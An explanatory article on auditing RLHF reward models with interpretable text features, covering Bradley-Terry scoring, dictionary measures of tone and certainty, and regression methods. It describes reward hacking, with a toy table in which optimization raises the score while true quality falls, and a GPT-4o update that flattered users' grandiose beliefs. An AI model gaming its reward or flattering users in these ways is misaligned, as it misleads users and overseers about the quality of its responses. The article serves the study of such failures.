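# Auditing reward models with interpretable text features instead of internal probes

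## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to audit one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for how good the response is. Companies use reward models to train chatbots. A language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores stand in for human judgement because people cannot grade every response the language model writes during training.

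A reward model learns its scoring rule from many examples in which people chose between responses, so its makers often do not know which properties of a text raise the score. Auditing the model means trying to identify those properties. Auditors can measure features that are visible in the text, such as word count, emotional tone or the number of hedges (expressions of uncertainty such as "perhaps"), and test which of them are associated with high scores. They can also examine the intermediate numbers that the reward model computes as it turns the text into a score.

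### From raters' choices to a score

The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to sample prompts for the language model to train on. Then, as raters, they ranked four to nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 preference pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected response.

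Developers ask people for comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), points out. Comparisons also suit qualities such as tone or politeness, which have no single correct answer to imitate.

To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, remove the last layer, which outputs probabilities for the next word, and attach a layer with a single output. They then fit that output to the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

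p(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and the function σ turns the difference between them into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as r(A) rises further above r(B).

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries rated responses from 21 language models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised the user to check a recent source. The rater chose the Ramaphosa answer. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives that answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts an 82% chance of the rater's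 actual choice. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, here 0.20. Had the rater chosen "Jacob Zuma", the penalty would have been 1.70, and training would have strongly raised the Zuma score relative to the Ramaphosa score. Developers repeat this over the whole dataset and keep the scoring rule with the lowest total penalty.

Adding ten to both scores would not change the result of this calculation. Only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is meaningful, so a score of 2.0 means little in isolation. Lambert stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives, and that every response in a comparison may be wrong. Because scores are relative, many audits also work with feature differences, such as the word count of one response minus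 the word count of the other.

The South African pair also shows why auditing is difficult. The chosen answer is correct, and it is also more cautious and longer, at 33 words to the rejected answer's two. The rater may have cared only about the facts, but the data don't record the reason for the choice, and a reward model can lower its penalty by giving credit for correctness, length or caution.

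### From the score to a trained language model

The language model then trains against the reward model. Training maximizes the average score of its responses minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a setting, τ, times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the starting model's. In the theoretical best solution, which Liu and colleagues set out, a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/τ), where r is its score. A smaller τ therefore means stronger optimization for the score.

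The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the danger with a toy example. A prompt has three possible answers with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model mixes quality with an irrelevant property that the worst answer has a lot of, and scores the answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Before training, the language model almost never gives the worst answer. The formula gives the following results for these numbers, with two values of τ chosen for illustration.

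| | Best answer | Middling answer | Worst answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Mild optimization (τ = 0.1) | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Strong optimization (τ = 0.005) | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

The score rises throughout. Quality rises with it at first and then falls below where it started.

Researchers call this failure reward hacking. Liu and colleagues say it occurs when optimization produces responses whose predicted reward is high but whose true value is not correspondingly high. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the behaviour must also lower the true reward. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one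 once it becomes a target. They also list other names for the problem, including reward gaming, overoptimization and specification gaming.

Reward hacking doesn't require intent. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that keeping high-scoring outputs can turn a rare error into a common one, even if the language model has no representation of the evaluator's weakness. A reward model that fits the raters' choices well can still be hacked, because training moves the language model towards responses that were rare or absent when the raters made those choices. Lambert describes an experiment from 2022 in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a language model against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from that reward model no longer came with higher scores from the other.

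Developers also get rewards from sources other than human choices. They often use automatic checkers for mathematics and code, and they frequently replace human raters with AI systems. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on preference pairs. Automatic checkers cover only what a program can verify. Liu and colleagues regard them as a complement to learned rewards, which remain necessary for helpfulness, tone and style.

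### Raters, reward model and trained model

An audit can therefore examine what raters reward, what the reward model rewards, or what the trained language model does. People often treat these as the same thing, but they can differ.

In an invented example, raters compare answers about how to fix a dripping tap. They choose the longer answer in 70 of 100 pairs because it usually includes a step that the shorter one leaves out, so they are rewarding completeness. The reward model learns only from their choices, and it learns to reward length itself. It scores an answer that explains each step twice above a short answer that is complete. The language model then trains against those scores and produces answers longer than any the raters saw, with several paragraphs of general plumbing advice before the first step. Longer answers do better at every stage, but for a different reason each time.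 An auditor who looked only at the raters' choices would not see that the reward model gives padding higher scores, and might wrongly blame the raters after looking only at the finished chatbot.

There is evidence of slippage at each point, starting with the raters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Raters also disagree with each other. In the InstructGPT project they agreed 72.6% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues noted that their method aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, not to "human values" in general. Pooling raters' judgments does not remove the problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a score fitted to many people's comparisons is not a neutral average of human preference, because it reflects a particular aggregation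 rule that depends on the sampling, the statistical model and the training loss.

Reward models also depart from their raters. The InstructGPT reward models predicted raters' choices with 72.4% accuracy when they had trained on data from those raters, and with 69.6% accuracy when they had not. This is respectable given how often the raters disagreed among themselves, but accuracy does not show which properties of the text the predictions depend on. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on PRISM and a second dataset. They found that on unfamiliar pairs the models relied too heavily on simple correlates of preference, such as length and compliance with the request. On PRISM, the models also learned which language model had written a response. Some of a reward model's preferences do not come from the raters at all. Christian, Thompson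 and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, kept the preference data and training procedure the same and changed only the language model from which they built the reward model. This changed which values the scores favoured.

The best-known case involving the trained language model is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it on 28 April because it endorsed almost anything users told it, including one user's feeling of being both "god" and a "prophet". Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked good on the company's metrics.

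A chatbot's behaviour does not necessarily show what its reward model rewards. For example, early chatbots sometimes refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process, and many users blamed RLHF. Lambert considers that inaccurate because the developers' guidelines for the data and the standing instructions given to the deployed chatbot played a part.

### When is a preference a bias?

Every reward model is meant to favour some responses over others. A preference counts as a reward model bias when it is consistent and the makers or users of the model would reject it on reflection. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* defines the "true reward" as the hypothetical reward function "that we would be happy to optimize". An auditor therefore asks whether anyone would be happy to see the language model optimized further towards what the reward model favours.

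Length is the standard example because a reward model can have good or bad reasons to favor longer answers. If a longer answer to a medical question scores higher because it mentions a dangerous drug interaction, the reward model is working as it should. If padding the same answer with repetition raises the score, few people would defend the result. Both cases can produce the same correlation between length and score, so an auditor also needs to know what the extra words contribute and, ideally, how the score changes when the length changes but the content stays the same.

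Other cases are harder to classify. A reward model may favour words of agency, which concern the pursuit of one's own goals (success, freedom), over words of communion, which concern bonds with others (love, friendship). Neither preference is a mistake, and reasonable people could disagree about them even after reflection. An audit can establish that the preference exists and how strong it is, but people have to decide whether to call it a bias, and the answer depends on whose reflection counts.

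### Two kinds of audit and the access they need

A text audit uses only texts and the scores or choices they received. The auditor collects responses, computes text features for each one, and tests which features predict a higher score or a win in a preference pair. In a simple variant, the auditor supplies the texts. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten reward models one question and had each model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible answer, between about 128,000 and 256,000 items per model. The method doesn't require access to a model's internals, so a company could allow an audit by returning scores for submitted texts without handing over the model. Text audits can also be applied to human raters, using a dataset of their choices and no reward model.

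An internal method reads or changes the reward model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and score. For example, the auditor can look for a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept such as flattery, then alter it to see whether the score changes. The main tools are probes and sparse autoencoders. Internal methods require access to the model's weights, the millions or billions of learned numbers that define the network, and enough computing power to run it. They let the auditor examine the calculation itself and may reveal something that no one thought to measure in the text. They can't be used on raters, who have no model activations to examine.

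Reward models and preference data are both hard to obtain. Christian and colleagues observed in 2025 that no major industry or nonprofit laboratory had openly released a reward model, so they studied ones from smaller developers and academic groups. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open language model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them. Outside auditors mostly depend on public datasets such as PRISM and on reward models that may differ from those behind commercial chatbots.

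Text audits need less access to the model than internal probes do, and a person without training in machine learning can read and dispute their results. But they test only what someone has decided to measure, and a reward model may respond to a property that nobody has named, or to one that merely correlates with word count or tone. How far can readable text features reveal what raters and reward models reward?

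## How are tone, certainty, agency and length measured in a text?

A text audit first gives each response a number for each text feature. Auditors can measure length with a simple count. For tone, certainty or agency, they usually count matches against a dictionary (a fixed list of words assigned to a category) or have a language model label each response using a written definition. The audit's conclusions depend on these numbers, and labeling a score "certainty" doesn't guarantee that it measures certainty.

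### Plain counts

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) computed twelve text features for 29,347 responses in PRISM. They measured length as the logarithm of the word count, so an increase from 50 to 100 words counts as much as one from 100 to 200. This fits the intuition that fifty extra words matter more in a short answer. They measured formatting as log(1 + n), where n is the number of lines with a list item, a heading or bold text. They added 1 because many responses have no such lines, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

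Researchers also measure other properties by counting. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) examines how language models' texts changed under different instructions. Zhou and Ackerman counted paragraphs, distinct words, numbers and percentages, and computed the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates reading difficulty from sentence and word length. Chen and colleagues measured coherence by counting defects. A response lost points if it broke off without final punctuation, invented the user's next turn, or if repeats made up more than 10% of its three-word sequences.

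An exact count can still be a poor measure of the quality it stands for. As a proxy for "factual and informative", Chen and colleagues counted numbers and capitalized words per 100 words, excluding words that begin a sentence. An invented date raises this figure as much as a real one. The answer "Jacob Zuma", which named the wrong South African president, would score 50, although their analysis would have excluded it for having fewer than three words.

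### Dictionaries

The best-known dictionary program is LIWC, short for Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count. The psychologist James Pennebaker and his colleagues developed it to analyse essays by people who had experienced trauma (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, *Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text*, 2025). Most LIWC scores are percentages of all the words in a text. For example, a positive emotion score of 4.20 for a blog means 4.2% of its words are on the positive emotion list.

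LIWC also produces four summary scores (Analytic, Clout, Authentic and Tone), which combine several categories and run from 1 to 99. A Tone score below 50 suggests negative emotion. The exact formulas are proprietary, so outsiders cannot trace a summary score back to particular words as they can with the percentages.

The origins of these scores matter when they are applied to chatbots. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) used them to detect when a company has replaced the language model behind a service. It traces Analytic to 50,000 college admission essays and Tone to about 1,000 online diaries from around 11 September 2001. Clout comes from five studies in which people of higher status used "I" less, and "we" and "you" more. A chatbot giving advice addresses its user as "you" in almost every sentence, so a high Clout score may reflect the format of advice rather than an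 authoritative tone. Authentic started as a measure of deception. LIWC's guide now describes it as a sign of how closely people monitor what they say, and it is unclear what that would mean for a language model.

Researchers usually measure agency and communion with the Big Two dictionary. In *The big two dictionaries* (2019), Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues built the dictionary's two word lists on the LIWC model and checked them against existing LIWC categories. Christian and colleagues used 263 of its words to compare reward models, along with 2,040 words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary 2, which covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. They scored each word as a complete answer, so surrounding text could not change its meaning, as it can when an auditor applies the same lists to full responses.

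Some programs add rules to the word list. VADER, a common tool for measuring sentiment, gives each word a weight for how positive or negative it is, then adjusts the total with five rules for things like negation and exclamation marks.

### From a word list to a score

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, published their matching rules in unusual detail. They had four language models judge everyday disputes from the online forum Reddit, and measured how confidently the models worded their explanations. Their list of boosters, words that express confidence, contains "clearly", "obviously", "definitely", "certainly", "undoubtedly", "unquestionably" and "absolutely". Their hedges are "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear", "uncertain" and all forms of "seem" and "appear". The score is

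certainty = 100 × (boosters − hedges) / word count

and the program computes it in five steps.

1. Convert the text to lower case, split it at the spaces and count the pieces. This gives the word count.
2. Search for each entry as a whole word. Without this word-boundary rule, "may" would also match the start of "maybe", and one hedge would count twice.
3. Where an entry ends in an asterisk, accept any ending. The entry "seem\*" matches "seems", "seemed" and "seemingly".
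4. Look at the three words before each match. If they include "not", "no", "never", "neither", "nor" or a contraction such as "isn't", discard the match.
5. Subtract the hedges from the boosters, divide by the word count and multiply by 100.

Dividing each count by the length of the text makes long and short responses comparable, since a 400-word text will usually contain more hedges than a 40-word one even if its author is no less sure.

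Choosing the words for the list takes the most judgement. "Reasonable" sounds tentative and was an early candidate for the hedge list, but when van Nuenen and Sachdeva read 200 randomly chosen uses of it and two similar words, they found no real hedges. About two thirds were plain assertions, such as "Your reaction is reasonable", so they removed the words. They warn that these choices may not suit other kinds of text.

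### Two answers scored by hand

Suppose a user asks whether to leave an office job and open a bakery. Both answers are invented.

Answer A: "Yes. You clearly have the skills and the ability to make this a success. Running a great bakery will certainly give you much more freedom."

Answer B: "It might work, but the early starts are hard on a family. Perhaps spend a few weekends helping friends who bake for a living. You may love it, or you could find that the first year is lonely and sad."

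The lists above are enough for certainty. Four small dictionaries can illustrate tone and agency: positive ("good", "great", "happy", "love"), negative ("bad", "sad", "lonely", "afraid"), agency ("success", "skills", "ability", "freedom") and communion ("love", "family", "friends").

Answer A has 25 words. It contains two boosters, "clearly" and "certainly", and no hedges, so its certainty is 100 × (2 − 0)/25 = 8. It also has one positive word and all four agency words. Answer B has 40 words. It contains four hedges, "might", "perhaps", "may" and "could", and no boosters, so its certainty is 100 × (0 − 4)/40 = −10. It also has one positive word, two negative words and three communion words.

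| | Answer A | Answer B | Feature difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 25 | 40 | −15 |
| Tone (positive minus negative words, per 100) | 4.0 | −2.5 | 6.5 |
| Certainty (boosters minus hedges, per 100) | 8.0 | −10.0 | 18.0 |
| Agency words per 100 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| Communion words per 100 | 0.0 | 7.5 | −7.5 |

The numbers match a reader's impression fairly well, but partly by luck. The most confident word in Answer A is "Yes", which is on neither list. The tone of Answer A depends entirely on "great", and would fall to zero if the answer called the bakery "small" instead. "Love" in Answer B counts towards both tone and communion, so the two features overlap regardless of how a reward model scores the answers.

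### Where the count goes wrong

In the sentence "The evidence does not clearly support this", the word "not" comes just before the booster "clearly", so the program applies its negation rule and discards the booster. The sentence then scores zero, which means neutral. That is better than recording it as confident, but the sentence expresses doubt.

The three-word window also produces errors in both directions. In "This is not, in my own view, clearly true", "clearly" still counts as a booster because "not" is five words back. "No, this is clearly a scam" gets no booster because "no" falls inside the window, even though the sentence is emphatic. "I'm not entirely sure" scores zero because it contains no entry from either list.

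Quotations cause a different error. In the sentence 'Your landlord is wrong that you are "definitely liable"', the word "definitely" counts as a booster even though the response rejects the quoted claim. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left quotations in because their texts contained few of them. A chatbot that edits letters or explains contracts will quote much more often.

Word lists can also miscount technical terms and words with more than one meaning or form. In mathematics, "absolutely continuous" names a property, but it would count as a booster. The statistical term "degrees of freedom" contains an agency word. The date "3 May" becomes a hedge once the text is in lower case, and "appear\*" also matches "appearance". Software engineering researchers have had the same problem with LIWC. Sajadi and colleagues reviewed 43 papers in that field and found complaints about specialist vocabulary,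 but 26 of the papers did not formally evaluate the tool.

Random errors of this kind mostly make real effects harder to detect, but errors concentrated in one type of text can produce a false effect. If a reward model gives higher scores to more technical answers, and those answers contain more phrases like "absolutely continuous", auditors could wrongly conclude that the model rewards confidence.

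Word rules also miss a lot. Chen and colleagues wrote rules, with a negation window of four words, to find requests for shorter or longer answers in PRISM participants' written feedback. An independent coder then read a sample of 222 comments and agreed with 77% of the rules' flags for shorter answers. But the rules found only an estimated 22% of requests for shorter answers and 18% of requests for longer ones, because people often ask indirectly, for instance by asking for more examples. Such rules can support a claim about the comments they flag, but not an estimate of how common the requests are.

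### Two meanings of "agency"

In the Big Two dictionary, a text scores high on agency if it contains many words about achievement, ability and independence. Linguists and psychologists also use "agency" in a grammatical sense, where a sentence expresses agency if its subject does something.

"Maria rebuilt the engine and sold the car" describes a person taking two actions, but it scores zero with the miniature dictionary. "Success and freedom came to Maria by luck" scores 25 per 100 words, although Maria does nothing. The two meanings of agency are related in ordinary writing, since texts with more verbs also tend to contain more agency words, but a score for one does not measure the other.

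To measure agency in the grammatical sense, an auditor needs either a parser (a program that identifies the subject and verb of each sentence) or a labeller with a definition such as "the user appears as someone who makes decisions and acts on them". An audit based on the Big Two dictionary can show that a reward model gives higher scores to texts with achievement words, but not that it does the same for texts in which people take charge of their lives.

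### Labels from a language model

A language model can apply a definition like that one to whole sentences, which avoids many of the errors above. Zhou and Ackerman combined this method with plain counts. For qualities such as depth of argument, they showed Gemini 2.5 Flash a task and two texts written for that task, and had the model pick the better text on each of a fixed list of dimensions. They randomized the order of the texts and withheld both the instructions behind each text and a panel's verdicts on its quality. An auditor of a reward model should likewise hide the scores. Otherwise, the labeller might call a response clearer just because it scored higher.

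A language model's labels need checking against human readers, and the results vary with the question. van Nuenen and Sachdeva had GPT-4.1-mini sort free-form advice about a dispute into five verdicts. On 59 responses, two human annotators agreed with each other 68% of the time, while the model agreed with one of them 48% of the time and with the other 56%. The model overused the "no verdict" category, assigning it to 40% of the responses, compared with 15–19% for the humans, probably because it treated hedged advice as a refusal to judge. In an audit, this error would create a false link between two features, because responses with more hedges would also seem to take fewer positions. The same model did much better on the simpler question of whether the advice blamed the narrator.

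In the same project, the two researchers counted hedges, such as "perhaps" and "maybe", in the written reasoning of three models and compared the counts with labels for whether the model had seriously re-examined its first verdict. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, used the most hedges, at 3.9 per 100 words. But the labeller found serious re-examination in only 14% of its reasoning texts, compared with 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The hedge count was a poor guide to whether a model had reconsidered its verdict.

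Labels are harder to audit than counts. Anyone can recount the boosters in Answer A, but a reader who doubts a label can only reread the text and disagree. Developers also build reward models from language models, so a language model that labels the text may share the reward model's errors. If both mistake length for thoroughness, the "thoroughness" label will predict the score very well, and the audit will have measured their shared error.

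### Short responses

Percentages are unstable in short texts, and responses in preference datasets are often short. The median response in PRISM has 57 words, so a single match adds 1.75 percentage points.

Word percentages are noisy in short responses. If a model uses positive emotion words at a steady rate of 4% and, as a rough approximation, each word is an independent draw, the standard deviation of the measured percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of words. With 57 words, the standard deviation is 2.6 percentage points, more than half the rate itself, and about one response in ten will contain no positive emotion words. With 500 words, it falls to 0.9 points. The feature difference between two short responses is even noisier because it includes the noise from both.

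Researchers handle noisy scores from short texts in several ways. LIWC leaves summary scores blank when a text has too few words, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva excluded explanations of fewer than 20 words. For their phrase lists, Chen and colleagues used log(1 + number of phrases) instead of percentages and included length as a separate feature. Averaging over thousands of responses also reduces the noise, so a dictionary can reveal a tendency across a dataset even when its score for any one response means little.

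### Does a named category add information?

Large samples do not help if a category fails to measure what its name suggests. Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, tested a related question outside reward modeling. They trained classifiers to predict which participants had a depression-related label, using five collections of English and Chinese speech with 52 to 275 participants each. The classifiers already used the output of neural networks that process speech or text, and the researchers checked whether adding LIWC scores improved the predictions.

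Three further tests replaced the LIWC scores with substitutes. The first mixed the categories together mathematically, which kept nearly all the information but left no column matching a named category. The second gave each participant someone else's real LIWC profile. The third drew random values for each category from its observed distribution. If participants' own words were helping, their real scores should have beaten the swapped and random ones.

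None of the eight planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. This is weak evidence against LIWC, because the test had little power. It treated each of the five collections as one observation and compared the result with all 32 ways of flipping the signs of the five differences, so even a gain in every collection could not have produced a p-value below about 0.03. The neural networks may also have already captured the information that LIWC measures. Yeh and colleagues still consider LIWC useful for describing a set of texts.

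Their broader point that readable features "are not self-validating explanations" applies directly to reward models. If an auditor adds 90 dictionary scores to a statistical model and it predicts rewards better, the improvement might come simply from having 90 more columns to fit. An easy way to check is to repeat the analysis with the scores shuffled between responses.

### Do text features match what raters perceive?

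Chen and colleagues tested their features more directly, by comparing them with the impressions of the people who had rated the responses. They based the test on the lens model, which psychologists have used since the 1950s to study judgement. In this model, people use cues to infer a quality they can't observe. For example, a rater who doesn't know the answer to a question can't observe whether a response is factual, and may go by its length, its use of numbers or its tone. These cues shape the rater's impression, which in turn shapes the rating. A text feature measures a cue, and may have little to do with the impression that an auditor wants to study.

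PRISM makes it possible to check the text features against people's impressions, because participants rated their chosen response after each conversation on seven attributes, such as whether it was factual or safe. For each attribute, Chen and colleagues predicted this rating from the differences between the chosen response and the alternatives on all twelve text features at once, comparing each participant only with themselves. An association of 0.08 means that a response one standard deviation higher on a feature, relative to its alternatives, received a rating 0.08 standard deviations higher on that attribute, with the other features held constant.

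| Text feature | Perceived attribute | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of defects | Well written and coherent | 0.09 |
| Viewpoint phrases ("on the other hand", "critics") | Covers several viewpoints | 0.08 |
| Numbers and capitalized words | Factual and informative | 0.01 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpful and relevant | 0.01 |
| Caution phrases ("be careful", "seek professional help") | Safe | −0.01 |
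| Length | Factual and informative | 0.09 |
| Length | Covers several viewpoints | 0.09 |
| Lists and headings | Helpful and relevant | 0.07 |

The researchers designed each of the first five features in the table as a proxy for the attribute beside it, but only two showed a clear association with that attribute. Length, which they had not designed as a proxy, was more strongly associated with factuality than the feature meant to capture it. All the associations are small, so even the better proxies account for little of what people perceived.

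The caution phrases probably failed partly because the list includes "risk", "harmful" and "dangerous", which appear in any response about a dangerous subject, whether it is careful or reckless. Another likely reason is that participants rated their chosen responses 85 out of 100 for safety on average, which left little variation to predict.

Some of the weak results depend on the method. When Chen and colleagues used the features of the chosen response alone, without subtracting those of the alternatives, the association between similarity to the prompt and perceived helpfulness rose to 0.07. Length remained the strongest correlate of perceived factuality, at 0.16. Participants rated only the responses they had already chosen, and only after the whole conversation, so they may have been partly justifying their choices.

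The test compares text features with perceptions, so it can't show whether the longer responses, which seemed more factual, were actually more accurate. To find out whether a proxy tracks real accuracy or appropriate caution, independent annotators would have to assess the responses without knowing the ratings, which Chen and colleagues recommend as a next step. Until then, an auditor who finds that caution phrases have no effect on a reward model's scores can conclude very little about whether the model rewards safety.

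## How does an audit get from measurements to a claim about what is rewarded?

Measuring the text features gives the auditor a table with one row per response and one column per feature. The auditor then looks for features that go with higher scores or more wins. Looking at one feature at a time can mislead because features are correlated. For example, a longer response usually has room for more list items, numbers and hedges. Auditors therefore use regression, which estimates a coefficient for each feature while holding the others constant.

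### Subtracting one response from the other

Suppose a response's appeal to a rater is a sum of three parts: one that depends only on the prompt, a contribution from each text feature, and a remainder for everything the auditor has not measured. The prompt's part is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. With two features, and no numbers for the remainder, the formula becomes

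p(A preferred to B) = σ(β₁ × Δlength + β₂ × Δcertainty)

where Δ marks a feature difference (A minus B) and β₁ and β₂ are the coefficients. Logistic regression finds the coefficients that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. Developers train reward models by the same criterion, so the audit amounts to fitting a very small reward model in which every input has a name. If raters tend to favour whichever response they see first, a constant inside the brackets absorbs that habit.

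Because features have different units, auditors usually standardize each feature difference before the fit by dividing it by its standard deviation across all pairs. The two invented answers about opening a bakery, for example, differed by 15 words and by 18 points of certainty, which can't be compared directly. If the standard deviations were 60 words and 6 points, the answers would differ by a quarter of a standard deviation in length and by three in certainty. Standardizing makes the coefficients comparable within a dataset, but they are less comparable between datasets, since one standard deviation of length may be 60 words in one and 200 in another.

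### Regressing scores with a fixed effect for each prompt

The auditor can also fit a reward model's scores directly, with a linear regression:

score = α(prompt) + β₁ × length + β₂ × certainty + error

The term α(prompt) is a fixed effect, a separate constant for each prompt that absorbs whatever the responses to that prompt have in common. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) used this form to audit an open reward model.

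Pooling responses to different prompts can reverse the apparent effect of a feature, as an invented example shows. Two responses to a request for a recipe contain 0 and 1 hedges and score 3.0 and 3.2. Two responses to a question about chest pain contain 4 and 5 hedges and score 0.5 and 0.7. Within each prompt, the response with one more hedge scores 0.2 points higher. But a single line fitted to all four responses has a slope of −0.58 points per hedge, because the responses to the medical question have more hedges and lower scores. An auditor who pooled the responses would conclude that the reward model penalizes hedging when it rewards it.

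When each prompt has exactly two responses, subtracting one from the other gives the same coefficients as fixed effects, but fixed effects can also use three or more responses at once. PRISM participants rated up to four responses to their opening prompt, so Chen and colleagues gave each conversation its own constant. They also added constants for the language model that wrote each response and for the response's position on the screen. Without the language model constants, if the best model also wrote long answers, the coefficient on length would include the effect of that model's other strengths.

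### Reading a coefficient

A logistic coefficient describes a change in odds, the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. Increasing the feature difference by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e^β, which is 1.35 for β = 0.3. If the responses were otherwise evenly matched, the odds rise from 1 to 1.35 and the probability of winning rises from 50% to 57.4%. If the response already had a 90% chance of winning, the same increase raises it only to 92.4%.

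A feature's effect on the win rate depends on the starting win rate, so *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) also reports an average effect. This is the average change in the regression's predicted win rate between positive and negative values of the feature, with length held constant. It is given in percentage points, which most readers find easier to judge than odds.

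With no controls, the coefficient for a yes-or-no feature is simple to calculate by hand. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 preference pairs from the training data of several reward models. When only one response had list-style formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The odds are 65.5/34.5, or 1.9, and the coefficient is the natural logarithm of the odds, 0.64. When only one response used technical jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time, which gives a coefficient of 0.18.

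### Fitting raters and reward model side by side

To find out what a reward model learned from its raters' preferences, the auditor fits the same features on the same response pairs twice, once to predict the raters' choices and once to predict the reward model's. In the following invented example, response A is one standard deviation longer than response B and one standard deviation less certain.

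| | Raters | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for length | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Coefficient for certainty | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Sum for response A | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Probability of choosing A | 0.475 | 0.574 |

Raters slightly prefer response B, which is shorter and more confident, but the reward model scores A higher. The coefficients show that the disagreement comes from length, which the reward model weights more heavily than the raters do. It weights certainty the same as they do. If its coefficient for certainty had been near zero, the model would not have been rewarding something the raters reward.

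Such a gap can also come from the method. Suppose raters choose the longer response in 60% of pairs, and a reward model has learned only that. It gives the longer response a slightly higher score every time. If the auditor records only which response scored higher, the reward model appears to choose the longer one in 100% of pairs, and the fitted coefficient grows without limit. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026), an econometrics paper, describes a milder case of this inflation and cautions against converting coefficients near 5, fitted to 96 pairs, into odds. The auditor can avoid the problem by fitting the regression to the reward model's predicted probability, σ of the score difference, instead of a win or a loss. The fits for the raters and the reward model then both give ln(60/40), or 0.41, provided the reward model's makers have not rescaled its scores.

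Unmeasured reasons for a choice distort the comparison in the other direction. Suppose one response in every pair contains a factual error, which shifts the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by 2 against it, and errors are unrelated to length. Length has a true coefficient of 0.6. If the auditor has not measured the errors, the fitted coefficient drops to 0.26, because the fit averages over pairs where the longer response is almost sure to win and pairs where it will probably lose. Mood points out in *Logistic Regression* that linear regression does not have this problem, and that because logistic regression does, researchers cannot directly compare its coefficients between groups or between models with different variables. Allison gives the same warning in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* for groups whose unexplained variation differs. Human raters get tired and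 disagree, so their choices almost certainly have more unexplained variation than a reward model's.

Ratios of coefficients are safer, because unmeasured reasons of this kind shrink all the coefficients by roughly the same factor. Suppose noise had halved both rater coefficients in the table, from true values of 0.4 and 0.6. The reward model would then be giving length 1.5 times as much weight as raters do, instead of three times, and certainty only half as much. With or without this correction, raters give length two thirds as much weight as certainty, while the reward model gives length twice as much weight as certainty.

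Differences in sign are also hard to attribute to noisy judgements, which would pull a correlation towards zero but would not normally reverse it. Bharadwaj and colleagues correlated feature differences with choices for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They used pairs in which a language model had rewritten a response to contain more of one feature. Averaged over the five, the correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Some of the difference in size may be an artefact, because they recorded the reward model's choices as wins and losses.

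### Controlling for what the auditor has measured

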